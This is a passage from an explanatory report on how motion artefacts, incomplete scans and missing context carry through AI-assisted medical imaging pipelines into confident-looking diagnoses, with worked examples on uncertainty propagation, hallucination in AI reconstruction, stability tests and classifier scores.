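# How poor or incomplete inputs become confident conclusions in AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment planning

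## The steps from a measurement to a treatment decision, and how error carries through them

Clinical AI is software that has learned from past cases to do part of the work of diagnosis or treatment planning. Different products sharpen scans, outline tumours, score retinal photographs for disease, draft radiology reports or calculate radiation doses. Most clinical AI works on images. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices onto the market, most of them for radiology.

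Software for diagnosis and treatment planning depends on its input, and in hospitals the input is often bad. A patient moves in the scanner, a camera is out of focus, or a laboratory value is a year old. The software often returns an answer anyway, and that answer can look the same as one based on perfect input, so a doctor who has only the answer can't tell that the input was bad.

According to JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), written by a joint committee of the international measurement bodies, a result should include both the measured value and its uncertainty. The committee views measurement broadly enough to include processes that are mostly computation, but much clinical software reports only the value.

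### One scan, six steps

A woman comes to an emergency department short of breath. Her doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot stuck in the arteries of the lung, and orders a CT angiogram. A technologist injects a dye that makes the arteries stand out on X-ray and asks her to breathe in and hold her breath while the scanner turns around her chest. She can't hold it, and she breathes out and shifts on the table before the scan ends.

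Six steps lie between that moment and her treatment. They form a pipeline, meaning that each step takes the previous step's output as its input.

| Step | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The patient, for a few seconds | Raw X-ray measurements |
| Reconstruction | Raw measurements | A stack of cross-sectional images |
| Analysis | Images | Marks, sizes, a score, a label |
| Report | Images, labels, the referral and history | Text |
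| Plan | The report, plus weight, kidney function, other drugs | A drug and dose, a further test, or discharge |
| Clinician's decision | Plan, report and the patient in the room | Treatment, or none |

The raw measurements still contain evidence that the patient moved, because readings from the start and end of the scan describe a chest in two different positions. Reconstruction, which computes an image from those readings, normally assumes the chest kept still. The mismatch produces smears and doubled edges, which AI methods may smooth away or replace with invented detail. Analysis software reduces the images to a score, the score becomes the sentence "no pulmonary embolism", and whoever writes the treatment plan works from that sentence, which doesn't mention the movement. A radiologist who looks at the images can add a warning to the report, but a program that takes only the label won't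 receive it.

Movement of this kind is common. Khera, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Deploying Clinical Process Improvement Strategies to Reduce Motion Artifacts*, reviewed 826 consecutive chest CTs from Massachusetts General Hospital in the spring of 2017. In 292 of them (35%), the patient had moved or breathed out in a way that limited the evaluation. The share was 60% among inpatients and 24% among outpatients. Khera and colleagues acknowledge that the rate at this one very large hospital may be higher than elsewhere. They write that such scans can lead to missed lesions and over-diagnosis, for example of embolism, and leave no reliable way to tell whether a lesion has grown since the last scan.

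### Four kinds of defect

Movement leaves artefacts, which are features of an image or recording that come from the capture or processing rather than the patient's body. On a chest CT, they can look like disease. *Auto-Detection of Motion Artifacts on CT Pulmonary Angiograms* describes smears that mimic a clot, vessels that seem to stop abruptly, and artefacts that make real nodules harder to find. Radiotherapy planners use 4DCT, which follows the chest through the breathing cycle. In *4DCT image artifact detection using deep learning*, Carrizales, Flakus and colleagues (2024) distinguish duplication, misalignment, truncation and interpolation artefacts in these scans.

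When coverage is partial, the image is correct but doesn't show everything needed to answer the clinical question. For example, the scan may stop above the base of the lungs, or the dye may be too thin in the small arteries to reveal anything there. *Optimal approach to performing and reporting computed tomography angiography*, a consensus statement from a working group of the European Society of Cardiology, limits a negative finding to the arteries the radiologist can read. If the radiologist can follow the arteries only as far as the segmental branches, the arterial images don't exclude clots in the smaller, subsegmental ones. If only the central arteries are readable, the scan excludes only central clots.

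An input can also be missing. Perhaps there is no earlier scan to compare with, nobody measured the patient's kidney function, or the image was never attached to the request.

The remaining kind is wrong or outdated context, such as last year's weight, a drug list from before the patient's last admission, or a previous scan that belongs to another patient. In these cases, every item is present and looks normal.

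The categories overlap (weak dye could count as an artefact or as partial coverage), but they help in deciding how to check for each problem. Software can often detect an artefact from the pixels. It can detect a missing input only if someone has specified which inputs to expect, and a wrong weight only by comparing it with another source. An image-quality check therefore cannot catch half of the problems on the list.

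Delfino and colleagues point out that doctors take images to answer specific questions about specific patients, so the quality they need varies with the task. An image is ungradable if it is too poor to support the diagnosis in question. The woman's scan may be ungradable for small clots but good enough to show a large pool of fluid around the lung.

### Doubt about the patient and doubt in the model

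Suppose that at one branch of an artery the smear could hide a clot or could be only a smear. An ideal reader, who had studied every chest CT ever made, would still not know. This is input uncertainty: doubt that comes from what the data fail to show, and which a better model cannot remove. Model uncertainty is doubt that comes from what the model has not learned. If the program has never met a patient with one lung, more training cases of that sort would help. The technical literature calls the two aleatoric and epistemic, and the standard way to separate them is

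$$H(Y \mid D) = \mathbb{E}\,H(Y \mid J, D) + I(J; Y \mid D)$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of how uncertain an answer is, *Y* is the diagnosis, *D* is the training data, and *J* is the true rule linking images to disease, which the model is trying to learn. The first term on the right is input uncertainty, which would remain even if we knew the rule. The second, the mutual information between the rule and the diagnosis, is the uncertainty that knowing the rule would remove.

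Theorists disagree about whether this split is coherent. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in it, and *Position* (2025) gives a simple example of one. A learner has narrowed its options to two models that make contradictory predictions, each with certainty. Model uncertainty is then maximal if measured by disagreement between the models, but close to zero under a different and equally respectable set of axioms, because hardly any candidate models remain.

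The most important objection for medicine comes from *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026). In Young's example, all training data come from place 0, where labels are coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label at place 1. If a user asks about place 1, a billion more examples from place 0 leave the uncertainty at one full bit, but a single observation at place 1 removes it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which new data one is allowed to collect. His theorem is about training data, but the same reasoning applies to the woman in the scanner. More training scans or a larger model won't settle whether the smear is a clot. A second scan of her chest might, and the cardiology consensus statement recommends one when image quality makes an angiogram non-diagnostic. The two terms remain useful as long as one reads them as pointing to different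 remedies.

A system's stated confidence can also be wrong. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so that nine in ten of the predictions it gives 90% confidence are correct. The survey *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025) treats calibration as a critical requirement for using uncertainty figures in clinical decisions. It covers segmentation, the marking of an organ's or lesion's boundary, which traditionally produces a single mask with no measure of uncertainty. Calibration is measured over a group of cases, and the choice of group matters a great deal.

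### The arithmetic of error

For numerical outputs the mathematics is old. If a result *y* is a function *f* of inputs *x₁, x₂, …*, each with standard uncertainty *u(xᵢ)*, and the inputs' errors are independent, then to first order

$$u^2(y) = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 u^2(x_i)$$

JCGM (2008) calls this the law of propagation of uncertainty. Each derivative is the output's sensitivity to one input, meaning how much the output changes when that input changes slightly.

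Suppose the woman's scan also shows a nodule, a small round spot in the lung. Software measures its diameter *d* and calculates the volume, *V = πd³/6*. Because the diameter is cubed, the relative uncertainty of the volume is about three times that of the diameter. A diameter of 8 mm with an uncertainty of 0.5 mm (6%) gives a volume of 268 mm³ with an uncertainty of about 50 mm³ (19%). If the movement doubles the uncertainty of the diameter, the uncertainty of the volume rises to about 100 mm³, though the tripling rule is less accurate for uncertainties this large. Software that prints only the volume shows 268 mm³ in both cases.

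Suppose nodules of 8 mm or more need a follow-up scan (a rule invented for this example), and the software measures a nodule at 7.6 mm. If errors are normally distributed, the chance that the nodule is really over the limit is about 2% with an uncertainty of 0.2 mm, and about 34% with an uncertainty of 1 mm. The label is "below threshold" in both cases. The formula misses this difference because a threshold is a step, and the slope of a step is zero everywhere except at the jump. It therefore gives the label an uncertainty of zero, even though the nodule may still be over the limit.

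A classifier also discards uncertainty when it returns only its most likely answer. It outputs "no embolism" whether its estimated probability for that answer is 51% or 99%, and the next step receives only the answer.

Thresholds are still usable. JCGM's guidance on testing items against a specification lets the parties choose acceptance limits that balance the risk of passing a bad item against the risk of rejecting a good one. They can do this only if the uncertainty is still available when they apply the limit. For steps that the linear formula can't handle, the committee recommends propagating a whole probability distribution through the calculation, usually by random sampling, and notes that the resulting distribution can serve as input to the next evaluation. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) applies this to magnetic resonance scans made from incomplete measurements. The network generates 20 plausible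 images that fit the same raw data, a segmentation program marks the organ on each, and the spread of the 20 measurements becomes the uncertainty of the final figure. This carries uncertainty through both reconstruction and segmentation, but the later steps must run 20 times.

All of this has assumed that the errors are independent. When they aren't, the variance gains a term for every pair of inputs:

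$$u^2(y) = \sum_i c_i^2 u^2(x_i) + 2\sum_{i<j} c_i c_j\, u(x_i)\,u(x_j)\,r_{ij}$$

where *cᵢ* is the sensitivity and *rᵢⱼ* the correlation between two errors. JCGM's illustration is ten resistors that a laboratory has calibrated against one and the same standard, itself uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and then joined in a row. If the standard is off, all ten are off in the same direction, and the total is uncertain by 1 ohm. Someone who treats the ten errors as independent gets 0.32 ohm, about a third of the truth.

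In the pipeline, the woman's scan is the shared standard. The program that looks for clots, the one that measures the nodule and the one that drafts the report all work from the same smeared images, so a smear that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Three outputs that agree then look like three pieces of evidence and may be little more than one. (Correlation can also help. An error common to two scans partly cancels when a doctor subtracts one nodule size from the other. A patient who moved during only one of them gets no such benefit.)

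### What processing can and cannot add

It is tempting to think that a clever enough later step could repair the scan. The data processing inequality sets the limit. Let *Y* be the true state of the patient, *X* the scan and *Z* anything that software computes from the scan. Then

$$I(X; Y) \ge I(Z; Y)$$

Processing a scan can remove information about the patient but can't add any. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove a corresponding result for two-way classification, that no preprocessing can lower the error rate of the best possible classifier.

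Preprocessing can help real classifiers because they fall short of the best possible one. Turgeman and Tirer study a classifier that learns from a finite number of examples and show that a suitable simplification of the data always lowers its approximate error. With 1,000 numbers per example, ten training examples per class and fairly well separated classes (a signal-to-noise ratio of 4), their formula gives an error of about 30%. Reducing the 1,000 numbers to 100 in the right way lowers the error to about 10%. The lowest possible error, reached by a classifier that knows the true distributions, is 2.3%. The reduction adds no information about the individual case, but it removes some of the irrelevant variation that leads to errors. Experiments from the early years of deep learning are consistent with this. *Effects of Image Degradations to CNN-based Image Classification* (2018) found that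 cleaning up hazy or motion-blurred images sometimes helped a classifier trained on clear ones, but never brought it near its accuracy on the originals. Training directly on degraded images worked better than cleaning them.

Prior knowledge can also improve an estimate. Suppose an organ's volume averages 100 ml across the population, with a standard deviation of 10 ml, and a patient's scan gives 140 ml. If the scan's error also has a standard deviation of 10 ml, the population average and the scan get equal weight, and the best estimate is 120 ml. If the scan is poor, with an error of 30 ml, the population average gets 90% of the weight and the best estimate is 104 ml. Over many patients, such estimates are more accurate on average than the raw measurements. But a worse scan moves the estimate closer to the population average, so a patient whose organ really is swollen can get a normal-looking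 result even when the statistical method is sound.

Delfino and colleagues write that AI can supply general anatomy but cannot add information about the individual patient. They cite a CT study by Jensen and colleagues in which three readers looked for liver metastases on standard-dose scans with conventional reconstruction and on low-dose scans with AI reconstruction. The AI images scored higher for quality (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5), but the readers found only 136 of 161 lesions (84.5%) on them, compared with 159 (98.8%) on the conventional images. Because the dose and the software changed together, the study cannot show how much of the loss came from each.

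### "No disease found", twice

The effect on a diagnosis is easy to calculate. Suppose that 10% of the patients who get a certain scan have the disease and that the software correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). On good images it finds 95% of the cases (its sensitivity), on poor images 60%. With *p* for prevalence, the risk that remains after a negative result is

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{p\,(1-\text{sensitivity})}{p\,(1-\text{sensitivity}) + (1-p)\,\text{specificity}}$$

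Of 1,000 patients with good images, 100 are ill. The software misses 5 of them and clears 810 of the 900 healthy patients, so 0.6% of the 815 patients with negative results are ill. Of 1,000 patients with poor images, it misses 40 who are ill, or 4.7% of the 850 with negative results. The second group's remaining risk is nearly eight times the first group's, but both groups receive the same result, "no disease found". A doctor who would order another test at any risk above 2% should order one for the second group but not the first. Poor images affect positive results less, lowering the chance that a flagged patient is ill from 51% to 40%, and further tests will often follow a positive result anyway.

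If 35% of scans are poor, as Khera and colleagues found, the average risk after a negative result across both groups is 2.1%. Software that reported 2.1% for every negative result would be perfectly calibrated over the whole hospital, but its figure would be too low for every patient with a poor scan and too high for everyone else. Four-fifths of the missed cases would be among the poor scans.

The example favours the software in one respect, because it assumes the same prevalence in both groups. In practice, sicker patients often can't keep still. Inpatients at Massachusetts General had defective scans two and a half times as often as outpatients, and *Auto-Detection of Motion Artifacts on CT Pulmonary Angiograms* notes that motion artefacts are especially common in patients who are critically ill or breathless. If prevalence among the poor scans is 20%, the risk after a negative result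 is 10%, the same as the average patient's risk before the scan in the original example.

A second reading of the same scans catches fewer missed cases than one might expect because, as with the resistors, the errors share a cause. Here, that cause is poor image quality. Suppose a second reader, human or software, has the same sensitivities as the first, and the two err independently on images of equal quality. Each misses about 17% of the sick patients overall, so treating their misses as independent across all patients predicts that both will miss 3.0%. The true figure is 5.8%, and almost all of these patients had poor scans.

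How far sensitivity falls on poor images is not settled. In 2024 *DeepMonitoring* reported that software for diagnosing keratitis, an inflammation of the cornea, from photographs had an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random diseased eye above a random one without the disease) of 0.973 on good images and 0.849 on poor ones. But the review *Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Pulmonary Embolism* cites a comparison by Ebrahimian and colleagues of 104 suboptimal angiograms with 226 optimal ones, in which embolism software did equally well on both. A 2026 test of stroke software on head CTs, *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, also found no significant effect of artefacts, but only 17 of its stroke cases had any, far too few to reveal an effect. The effect probably differs by product and by defect, so a hospital can't assume that its own software will do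 as well on poor images as on good ones.

*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) describes a case close to the worked example. Software looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs from general practices. It marked none of the images as poor, but human quality controllers judged 68 of them (18.6%) ungradable. Results for the two groups can be calculated by subtracting one of the study's tables from the other. On the images that passed the human check, the software found 12 of 15 cases, and 3 of its 233 negative results were wrong (1.3%). On the ungradable images, it found 2 of 4 cases, and 2 of its 58 negative results were wrong (3.4%). Four cases are too few to support a conclusion by themselves. The true gap could also be wider than the tables suggest, because the software was judged against human grading of the images. If blur hid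 disease from both the graders and the software, the result would count as a correct negative.

Some studies avoid the problem by excluding poor inputs beforehand. *AI-Based Pulmonary Embolism Detection*, also from 2026, excluded angiograms with weak dye in the main pulmonary artery and lists this among its limitations. Its accuracy figures therefore don't cover such scans, but a hospital will run the software on them too.

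## How reconstruction and enhancement turn poor scans into clean images

A radiologist who sees smears and doubled edges on a chest CT knows to trust it less. Older reconstruction methods turn bad measurements into visibly bad images, so radiologists get this warning even though the methods weren't designed to provide it. Methods that learn from past scans can turn the same measurements into an image that looks as clean as any other.

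### More unknowns than measurements

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to an image. It collects them one after another, and a complete set takes a long time, so hospitals speed up the scan by collecting only some of them. At 4-fold acceleration, the scanner collects about a quarter of the data and software estimates the rest.

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, write the task as

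$$y = Ax + e$$

Here *x* is the image, a list of *N* pixel values, *A* stands for the physics that turns an image into measurements, *y* is the list of *m* measurements, and *e* is noise. When *m* is smaller than *N*, infinitely many images fit the same measurements, even without noise. Any two of them differ by a pattern *v* for which *Av* = 0. These patterns make up the null space (or kernel) of *A* and are the changes to an image that the scanner can't register.

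If a scanner measures only the sum of an image's two pixels and reads 10, the image could be (8, 2), (5, 5) or (2, 8). The null space consists of every pattern that adds to one pixel what it takes from the other, which leaves the sum unchanged. The reading doesn't favour any of these images, and checking the finished image against it doesn't help, because all three add up to 10.

Different images can fit the same incomplete measurements, so the software needs an assumption about what images look like to choose between them. For example, if a scan measures only that two pixels sum to 10, their values could be (5, 5), (8, 2) or (2, 8). Older methods use a written rule, such as "prefer the flattest image", which gives (5, 5). A learned method takes its assumption from training scans. If nearly all the training patients with a sum of 10 had (8, 2), the network returns (8, 2). This will be right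 for most patients, which is why these methods work so well, but the network will also return (8, 2) for a patient whose true values are (2, 8).

Enhancement, which alters a finished image, has the same problem. A pixel in a coarse image is roughly the average of several smaller ones, so a program that sharpens the image has to divide a known total among the smaller ones, as in the two-pixel example. Enhancement software that receives only the finished image also can't check its result against the scanner's raw measurements.

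### What realism costs

Suppose 1,000 patients have a reading of 10. Of these, 900 are healthy and have pixel values of (8, 2), while 100 have a disease that reverses them to (2, 8). The table compares three methods, with squared error summed over both pixels.

| Method | Average squared error | Do the images look real? | Sick patients shown as sick | Healthy patients shown as sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
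| Return the average, (7.4, 2.6) | 6.5 | No, the contrast is too low | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 |
| Always return the commonest pattern | 7.2 | Yes | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 |
| Draw a pattern at random, in proportion to how common it is | 13.0 | Yes | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 |

The first method has the lowest possible error, but its output doesn't look like any real patient's tissue, and on a real scan it would appear as blur. The third method's 1,000 images show 900 healthy patterns and 100 diseased ones, as in the real population, so no one could tell the set from a set of true images. But its error is twice that of the first method, and 90 of its 100 diseased images belong to healthy people.

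This is the perception-distortion trade-off. Distortion is the average distance between an output and the truth. Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs as a group resemble real images. When measurements leave room for doubt, a method generally can't have the best of both. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, cite work on this trade-off which suggests that the pursuit of realistic images itself raises the risk of hallucination, meaning plausible content in an output that the input does not support. The 90 healthy people with a diseased image are a simple case. (Many researchers also count the reverse, a realistic image from which a real feature has vanished.)

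The second method is also worrying, because its error is only 11% above the minimum and every image looks real, but it shows no disease in anyone. None of the three methods can separate the sick from the healthy, because both groups gave the same reading and, by the data processing inequality, no later step can restore the difference.

### Losing the reader's warning

*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc et al., 2025), an FDA review, shows two faulty CT images. One has lines across it because the scanner covered too narrow a range of angles. Anyone can see the lines, and an expert can trace them to their cause. An AI model produced the other image by enlarging a scan whose resolution had been reduced 4-fold. It shows two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that the patient didn't have, and these errors become evident only when the image is compared with the original.

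For this reason Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as a plausible error, which may be harmful or benign for the task. They argue that an AI device could make fewer harmful errors than a conventional one and still lead to worse outcomes. As a made-up example, suppose an older method loses a lesion in 10 of 1,000 scans, but 9 of the 10 look so bad that the radiologist orders a repeat, so one patient goes home with a missed lesion. If a new method loses a lesion in only 4 of 1,000 scans, but all 4 look fine, four patients go home with a missed lesion.

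Delfino and colleagues added a simulated lesion to a real brain MRI from fastMRI, a public collection of raw scan data, and reconstructed the image with a conventional method and with a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network. Both reconstructions showed the lesion at 4-fold acceleration, but neither did at 8-fold. The conventional 8-fold image was so poor that a radiologist would probably have noticed and allowed for it, but the U-Net image looked good enough for diagnosis.

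The faster scan captured too little information about the lesion for either the network or the conventional method to show it. The network caused harm through how it made the rest of the image look.

### Why accuracy brings instability

The two-pixel scanner did not measure the difference between the pixels at all, but real scanners often pick up such patterns faintly. Suppose a second measurement records one hundredth of the difference between left and right, so that a healthy patient gives 0.06 and a sick one −0.06. A method can now tell them apart, but to recover the full difference it must multiply the measurement by 100, which amplifies noise by the same factor. If noise shifts a healthy patient's measurement by −0.12, the result is −0.06, and the method produces the sick patient's image.

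Gottschling and colleagues prove that if the difference between two images barely affects the measurements, any method that recovers both images well must be unstable, meaning that small changes in the measurements cause large changes in the image. The instability grows as the accuracy improves. A method can avoid it by ignoring the faint difference in the measurements and returning the same image in both cases, so stability alone doesn't make a method safe.

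They also prove that hallucination doesn't require instability. A method that recovers a nearly invisible detail in one patient's image will add that detail to the image of an otherwise identical patient who doesn't have it. To demonstrate this, they added drawings of Mickey Mouse and a thumb to a brain image and trained a network to reconstruct it from 20% of the usual measurements. When they gave the network measurements of the same brain without the drawings, Mickey Mouse still appeared in the reconstruction, but the thumb didn't.

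These theorems apply to every reconstruction method, including the older ones. Gottschling and colleagues also prove that networks free of such hallucinations exist, provided the designer has enough information about the images that can occur. That condition is hard to meet for rare diseases. They write that hallucinations "are not rare events", but their proof only establishes a probability above zero, which could still be small. For methods whose images are realistic and fit the measurements, Iagaru and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how large a falsely added detail can be. They also show that methods will inevitably transfer some small details if they are very stable or if their candidate images for one scan lie close together.

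### The 2020 stability tests, and the argument since

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020) ran three kinds of test on six networks, four for MRI and two for CT. These early experiments made the instability of such networks a public concern.

In the first test, an algorithm searched for the small change to an image that would most damage its reconstruction. Three MRI networks (Deep MRI, AUTOMAP and MRI-VN) produced severe artefacts from changes that a person could barely see, and the CT network Med 50 was moderately affected. A doctor would reject the images produced by the largest perturbations, but the smallest one tried on Deep MRI produced a wrong image with no obviously unphysical features. Conventional methods were unaffected on the same data.

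Next they added small, clearly visible details (card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT") to stand in for something like a small tumour. The CT network Ell 50 lost all of them, though it had been trained only on images of ellipses. DAGAN, an MRI network, blurred them badly. Deep MRI kept them, although it was one of the networks most sensitive to tiny perturbations.

The last test gave the networks more data than they had received in training. A conventional method improves with more data, but Ell 50, Med 50 and DAGAN got worse. The preprint *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019) also reports that MRI-VN levelled off and only Deep MRI improved.

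In a University of Cambridge statement, project leader Anders Hansen said that "the tiniest corruption, such as may be caused by a patient moving" can change the result greatly. The tests don't show this for ordinary movement, because the damaging perturbations came from a search algorithm. Antun and colleagues found that one perturbation still damaged the image after they mixed random noise into it, so the damage doesn't depend on reproducing that perturbation exactly. They also acknowledged that large statistical tests might show that such artefacts are infrequent.

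One quick reply, *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020), found standard networks resilient both to noise and to deliberately chosen perturbations. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) found that conventional methods were also vulnerable to perturbations designed for them. All the methods tested suffered similarly when the test data differed from their tuning data, and those with better overall image quality also recovered fine details better. A theoretical paper, *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022), accepted that networks often can't give highly accurate answers stably, but showed that they can be robust when the noise is already high.

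Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, used a search algorithm to make two well-known networks draw a short white line in the middle of knee and brain images. It nearly always succeeded. The altered inputs were almost identical to the originals, scoring 1.00 on SSIM, a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. The reconstructions scored between 0.68 and 0.98, depending on the network and the body part. Buğday and colleagues conclude that such hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone, but their experiment doesn't test that. To have the same effect, random noise would have to resemble the pattern that the algorithm searched for. They also note that researchers haven't agreed on whether conventional methods are more stable.

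### Errors on ordinary scans

Errors that arise without an attacker matter more to hospitals, but the evidence on them is more limited. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) presents a method that flags suspicious patches in a reconstruction. Its developers applied it to U-Net reconstructions of four MRI images at only 3-fold acceleration, reviewed the flagged patches with a medical officer, and found some kind of anomaly in the great majority. Four images are too few to estimate a rate, but nobody had tampered with them. According to *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025), the risk rises with acceleration.

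Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product, used on accelerated brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and 95.7% of sequences (a sequence is one series of images within an MRI exam) looked at least as good as the standard version. But 84.8% of the sequences had new artefacts, and the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were less clearly outlined. In two patients, new artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, and only the other sequences in the exam showed there was no lesion. Iagaru and colleagues go too far in citing the study as evidence that hallucinations are common in MRI, because a new artefact isn't necessarily plausible, and the readers in the study did notice these.

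Delfino and colleagues cite the case of a 30-year-old man whose hip MRI, reconstructed with neural networks, showed cartilage damage that he didn't have. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* warns that too much smoothing can imitate the smudged look of a cancer in the inner part of the gland, and that faint findings next to the capsule, the gland's outer edge, can disappear.

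### The case for faster scans

Despite these risks, hospitals see benefits from AI reconstruction every day. A shorter scan gives the patient less time to move, which prevents some of the defects described at the start of this report. It also frees the scanner sooner for other patients. According to UCLA Health's own figures, appointment waits at its clinics with AI protocols fell to about a quarter of what they had been. AI reconstruction is also meant to let hospitals use less radiation in CT and less radioactive tracer in nuclear medicine.

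Several reader studies found little or no loss of quality. What they asked the readers to do matters for how far that finding reaches.

In *Deep Learning Enables 60% Accelerated Volumetric Brain MRI While Preserving Quantitative Performance*, Bash, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran a prospective trial, at several hospitals, of brain scans that took 60% less time, and examined image quality and whether measurements taken from the images stayed consistent. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* compared accelerated and conventional exams of the brain, spine and related areas in 26 patients, using a product from the same Deep Resolve family. Blinded raters found the quality comparable, and the researchers saw no clear case of hidden disease. But even if all 26 patients had a lesion that could vanish, finding no losses would be compatible with a true loss rate of up to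 11%. Some doctors at that hospital prefer to mix accelerated and conventional sequences for this reason.

*Optimizing Image Quality with High-Resolution, Deep-Learning-Based Diffusion-Weighted Imaging in Breast Cancer Patients* compares an AI-based sequence with a standard one in 38 women. The AI-based sequence was 22% faster, and readers rated it higher for sharpness and for their own diagnostic confidence. Tumour diameters were about 6% smaller on both sequences than on the contrast-enhanced reference. Hospitals can also use AI to get more detail instead of a faster scan. In *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla*, the AI protocol halved the pixel width from 0.4 to 0.2 mm in most sequences and still took slightly less time, 9½ minutes against a little over 10.

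These results support using the methods to measure brains, follow known tumours and produce images that radiologists find easy to read. They provide much less evidence about finding a small lesion that nobody expects. A quality score for a whole sequence doesn't show how small a lesion can be and still be visible, and all the women in the breast study had cancers already large enough to have been diagnosed. In the low-dose liver CT study described earlier, readers did have to find lesions, and they missed more of them on the AI images.

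### Three ways to grade an image

Delfino and colleagues divide measures of image quality into subjective, numerical and task-based types. The table shows how all three apply to their brain example and to the liver study.

| Measure | How it works | 8-fold brain scan | Low-dose liver CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Readers score the overall quality, often from 1 to 5 | AI image seems adequate | AI images better |
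| Numerical | A formula compares the image with a reference, or its signal with its noise | AI image at 8-fold has less error than the conventional 4-fold image that still shows the lesion | AI images better (signal-to-noise ratio 4.2 against 3.5) |
| Task-based | Readers or a program look for a specified disease, and researchers compare their answers with the truth | AI image fails, because the lesion is gone | AI images worse (readers found fewer metastases) |

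Numerical measures fail here because they average over the whole image. The most common one in MRI research is PSNR, which expresses the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. If a reconstruction erases a lesion of volume *v* from a brain of volume *V*, and the lesion differed from its surroundings by *c*, PSNR falls by roughly

$$10\,\log_{10}\!\left(1 + \frac{v}{V}\cdot\frac{c^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

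Erasing a small stroke from a brain scan barely changes an image-quality score based on mean squared error. If the stroke is 100 mm³, about 6 mm across, in a brain of 1.4 million mm³, erasing it raises the error by 0.7% and lowers the score by 0.03 decibels, even if the lesion stands out by ten times the typical error in a pixel. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) get the same 0.03 from their own error model in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*. Developers often train networks to optimise a score of this kind, which makes the problem worse.

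Subjective scores are limited too, because radiologists disagree. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a public contest between reconstruction methods, readers' agreement in ranking images was 0.46 and 0.39, where 1 is perfect, according to Mai and colleagues.

Task-based tests measure what matters to the patient, but they are expensive, and a good result for liver metastases may not hold for strokes. A cheaper version replaces the readers with a model observer, a program that looks for one specified lesion against a background whose statistics are known. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found none that had used one. Only 18 (6.8%) recorded both a numerical score and a reader assessment on the same data. The reviewers took these counts from titles, abstracts and index terms, so the true numbers are probably higher. No named dataset in the studies covered acute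 stroke or bleeding, so researchers have to add artificial lesions to other people's scans, as Delfino and colleagues did. The review counted only what researchers measured, so it doesn't show how often a reconstruction in clinical use erases a lesion.

US regulators allow many imaging products onto the market for a very general purpose, such as producing images of the whole body. Delfino and colleagues, who work at the FDA but write in their own name, explain that the evidence for such products consists of laboratory tests and overall judgements of image quality, and generally includes nothing about particular diagnoses. A manufacturer that wants to advertise a specific task may submit evidence for it. Without that evidence, a hospital can't assume that anyone has tested the software for the disease its doctors are looking for.

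## Why image classifiers give high scores to degraded images

After reconstruction and enhancement have produced an image, analysis software labels it. Much of this software consists of classifiers, which choose an answer from a fixed list and give it a score. A high score doesn't show that the scan was good enough to support a confident answer, partly because of how the software calculates it. A doctor who sees "embolism, 95%" may still assume that the scan was good enough.

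### From pixels to a label

Suppose a classifier has two possible answers, "embolism" and "no embolism". Its input is a grid of pixel values. A neural network converts the grid, layer by layer, into features, which are numbers that rise when the image contains a certain pattern, such as an edge or a vessel that ends abruptly. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. This gives one raw score for each answer. The softmax function then converts the raw scores *z₁, …, z_K* into percentages:

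$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Finally, the program compares the percentage with a threshold, often 50%, and passes on a label.

Raw scores of 4 for embolism and 1 for no embolism give 95% for embolism. So do scores of 3 and 0, or −5 and −8. Only the differences between raw scores affect the percentage, because adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction used to calculate it by the same number, which cancels out.

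The softmax can hide a poor image. Scores of 4 for "embolism" and 1 for "no embolism" might come from a sharp scan with many features that fit an embolism. Scores of −5 and −8 might come from a blurred scan that fits neither answer, but fits "embolism" a little less badly. The softmax gives both scans the same probability of embolism, because it depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 3 in each case.

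### No place for "cannot tell"

The percentages for the listed answers always add up to 100. Given a photograph of a cat, the embolism program will still divide 100% between "embolism" and "no embolism". Programs that look for many findings at once usually score each one separately, but "yes" and "no" still add up to 100% for each finding.

A score of 50% is the closest a two-class image classifier can come to an output of "cannot tell", but that score could come from an unreadable scan or from a perfect scan of a borderline case. A threshold then converts the score into a yes or no, which removes even this sign of uncertainty.

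Developers can add another answer to the list.

 

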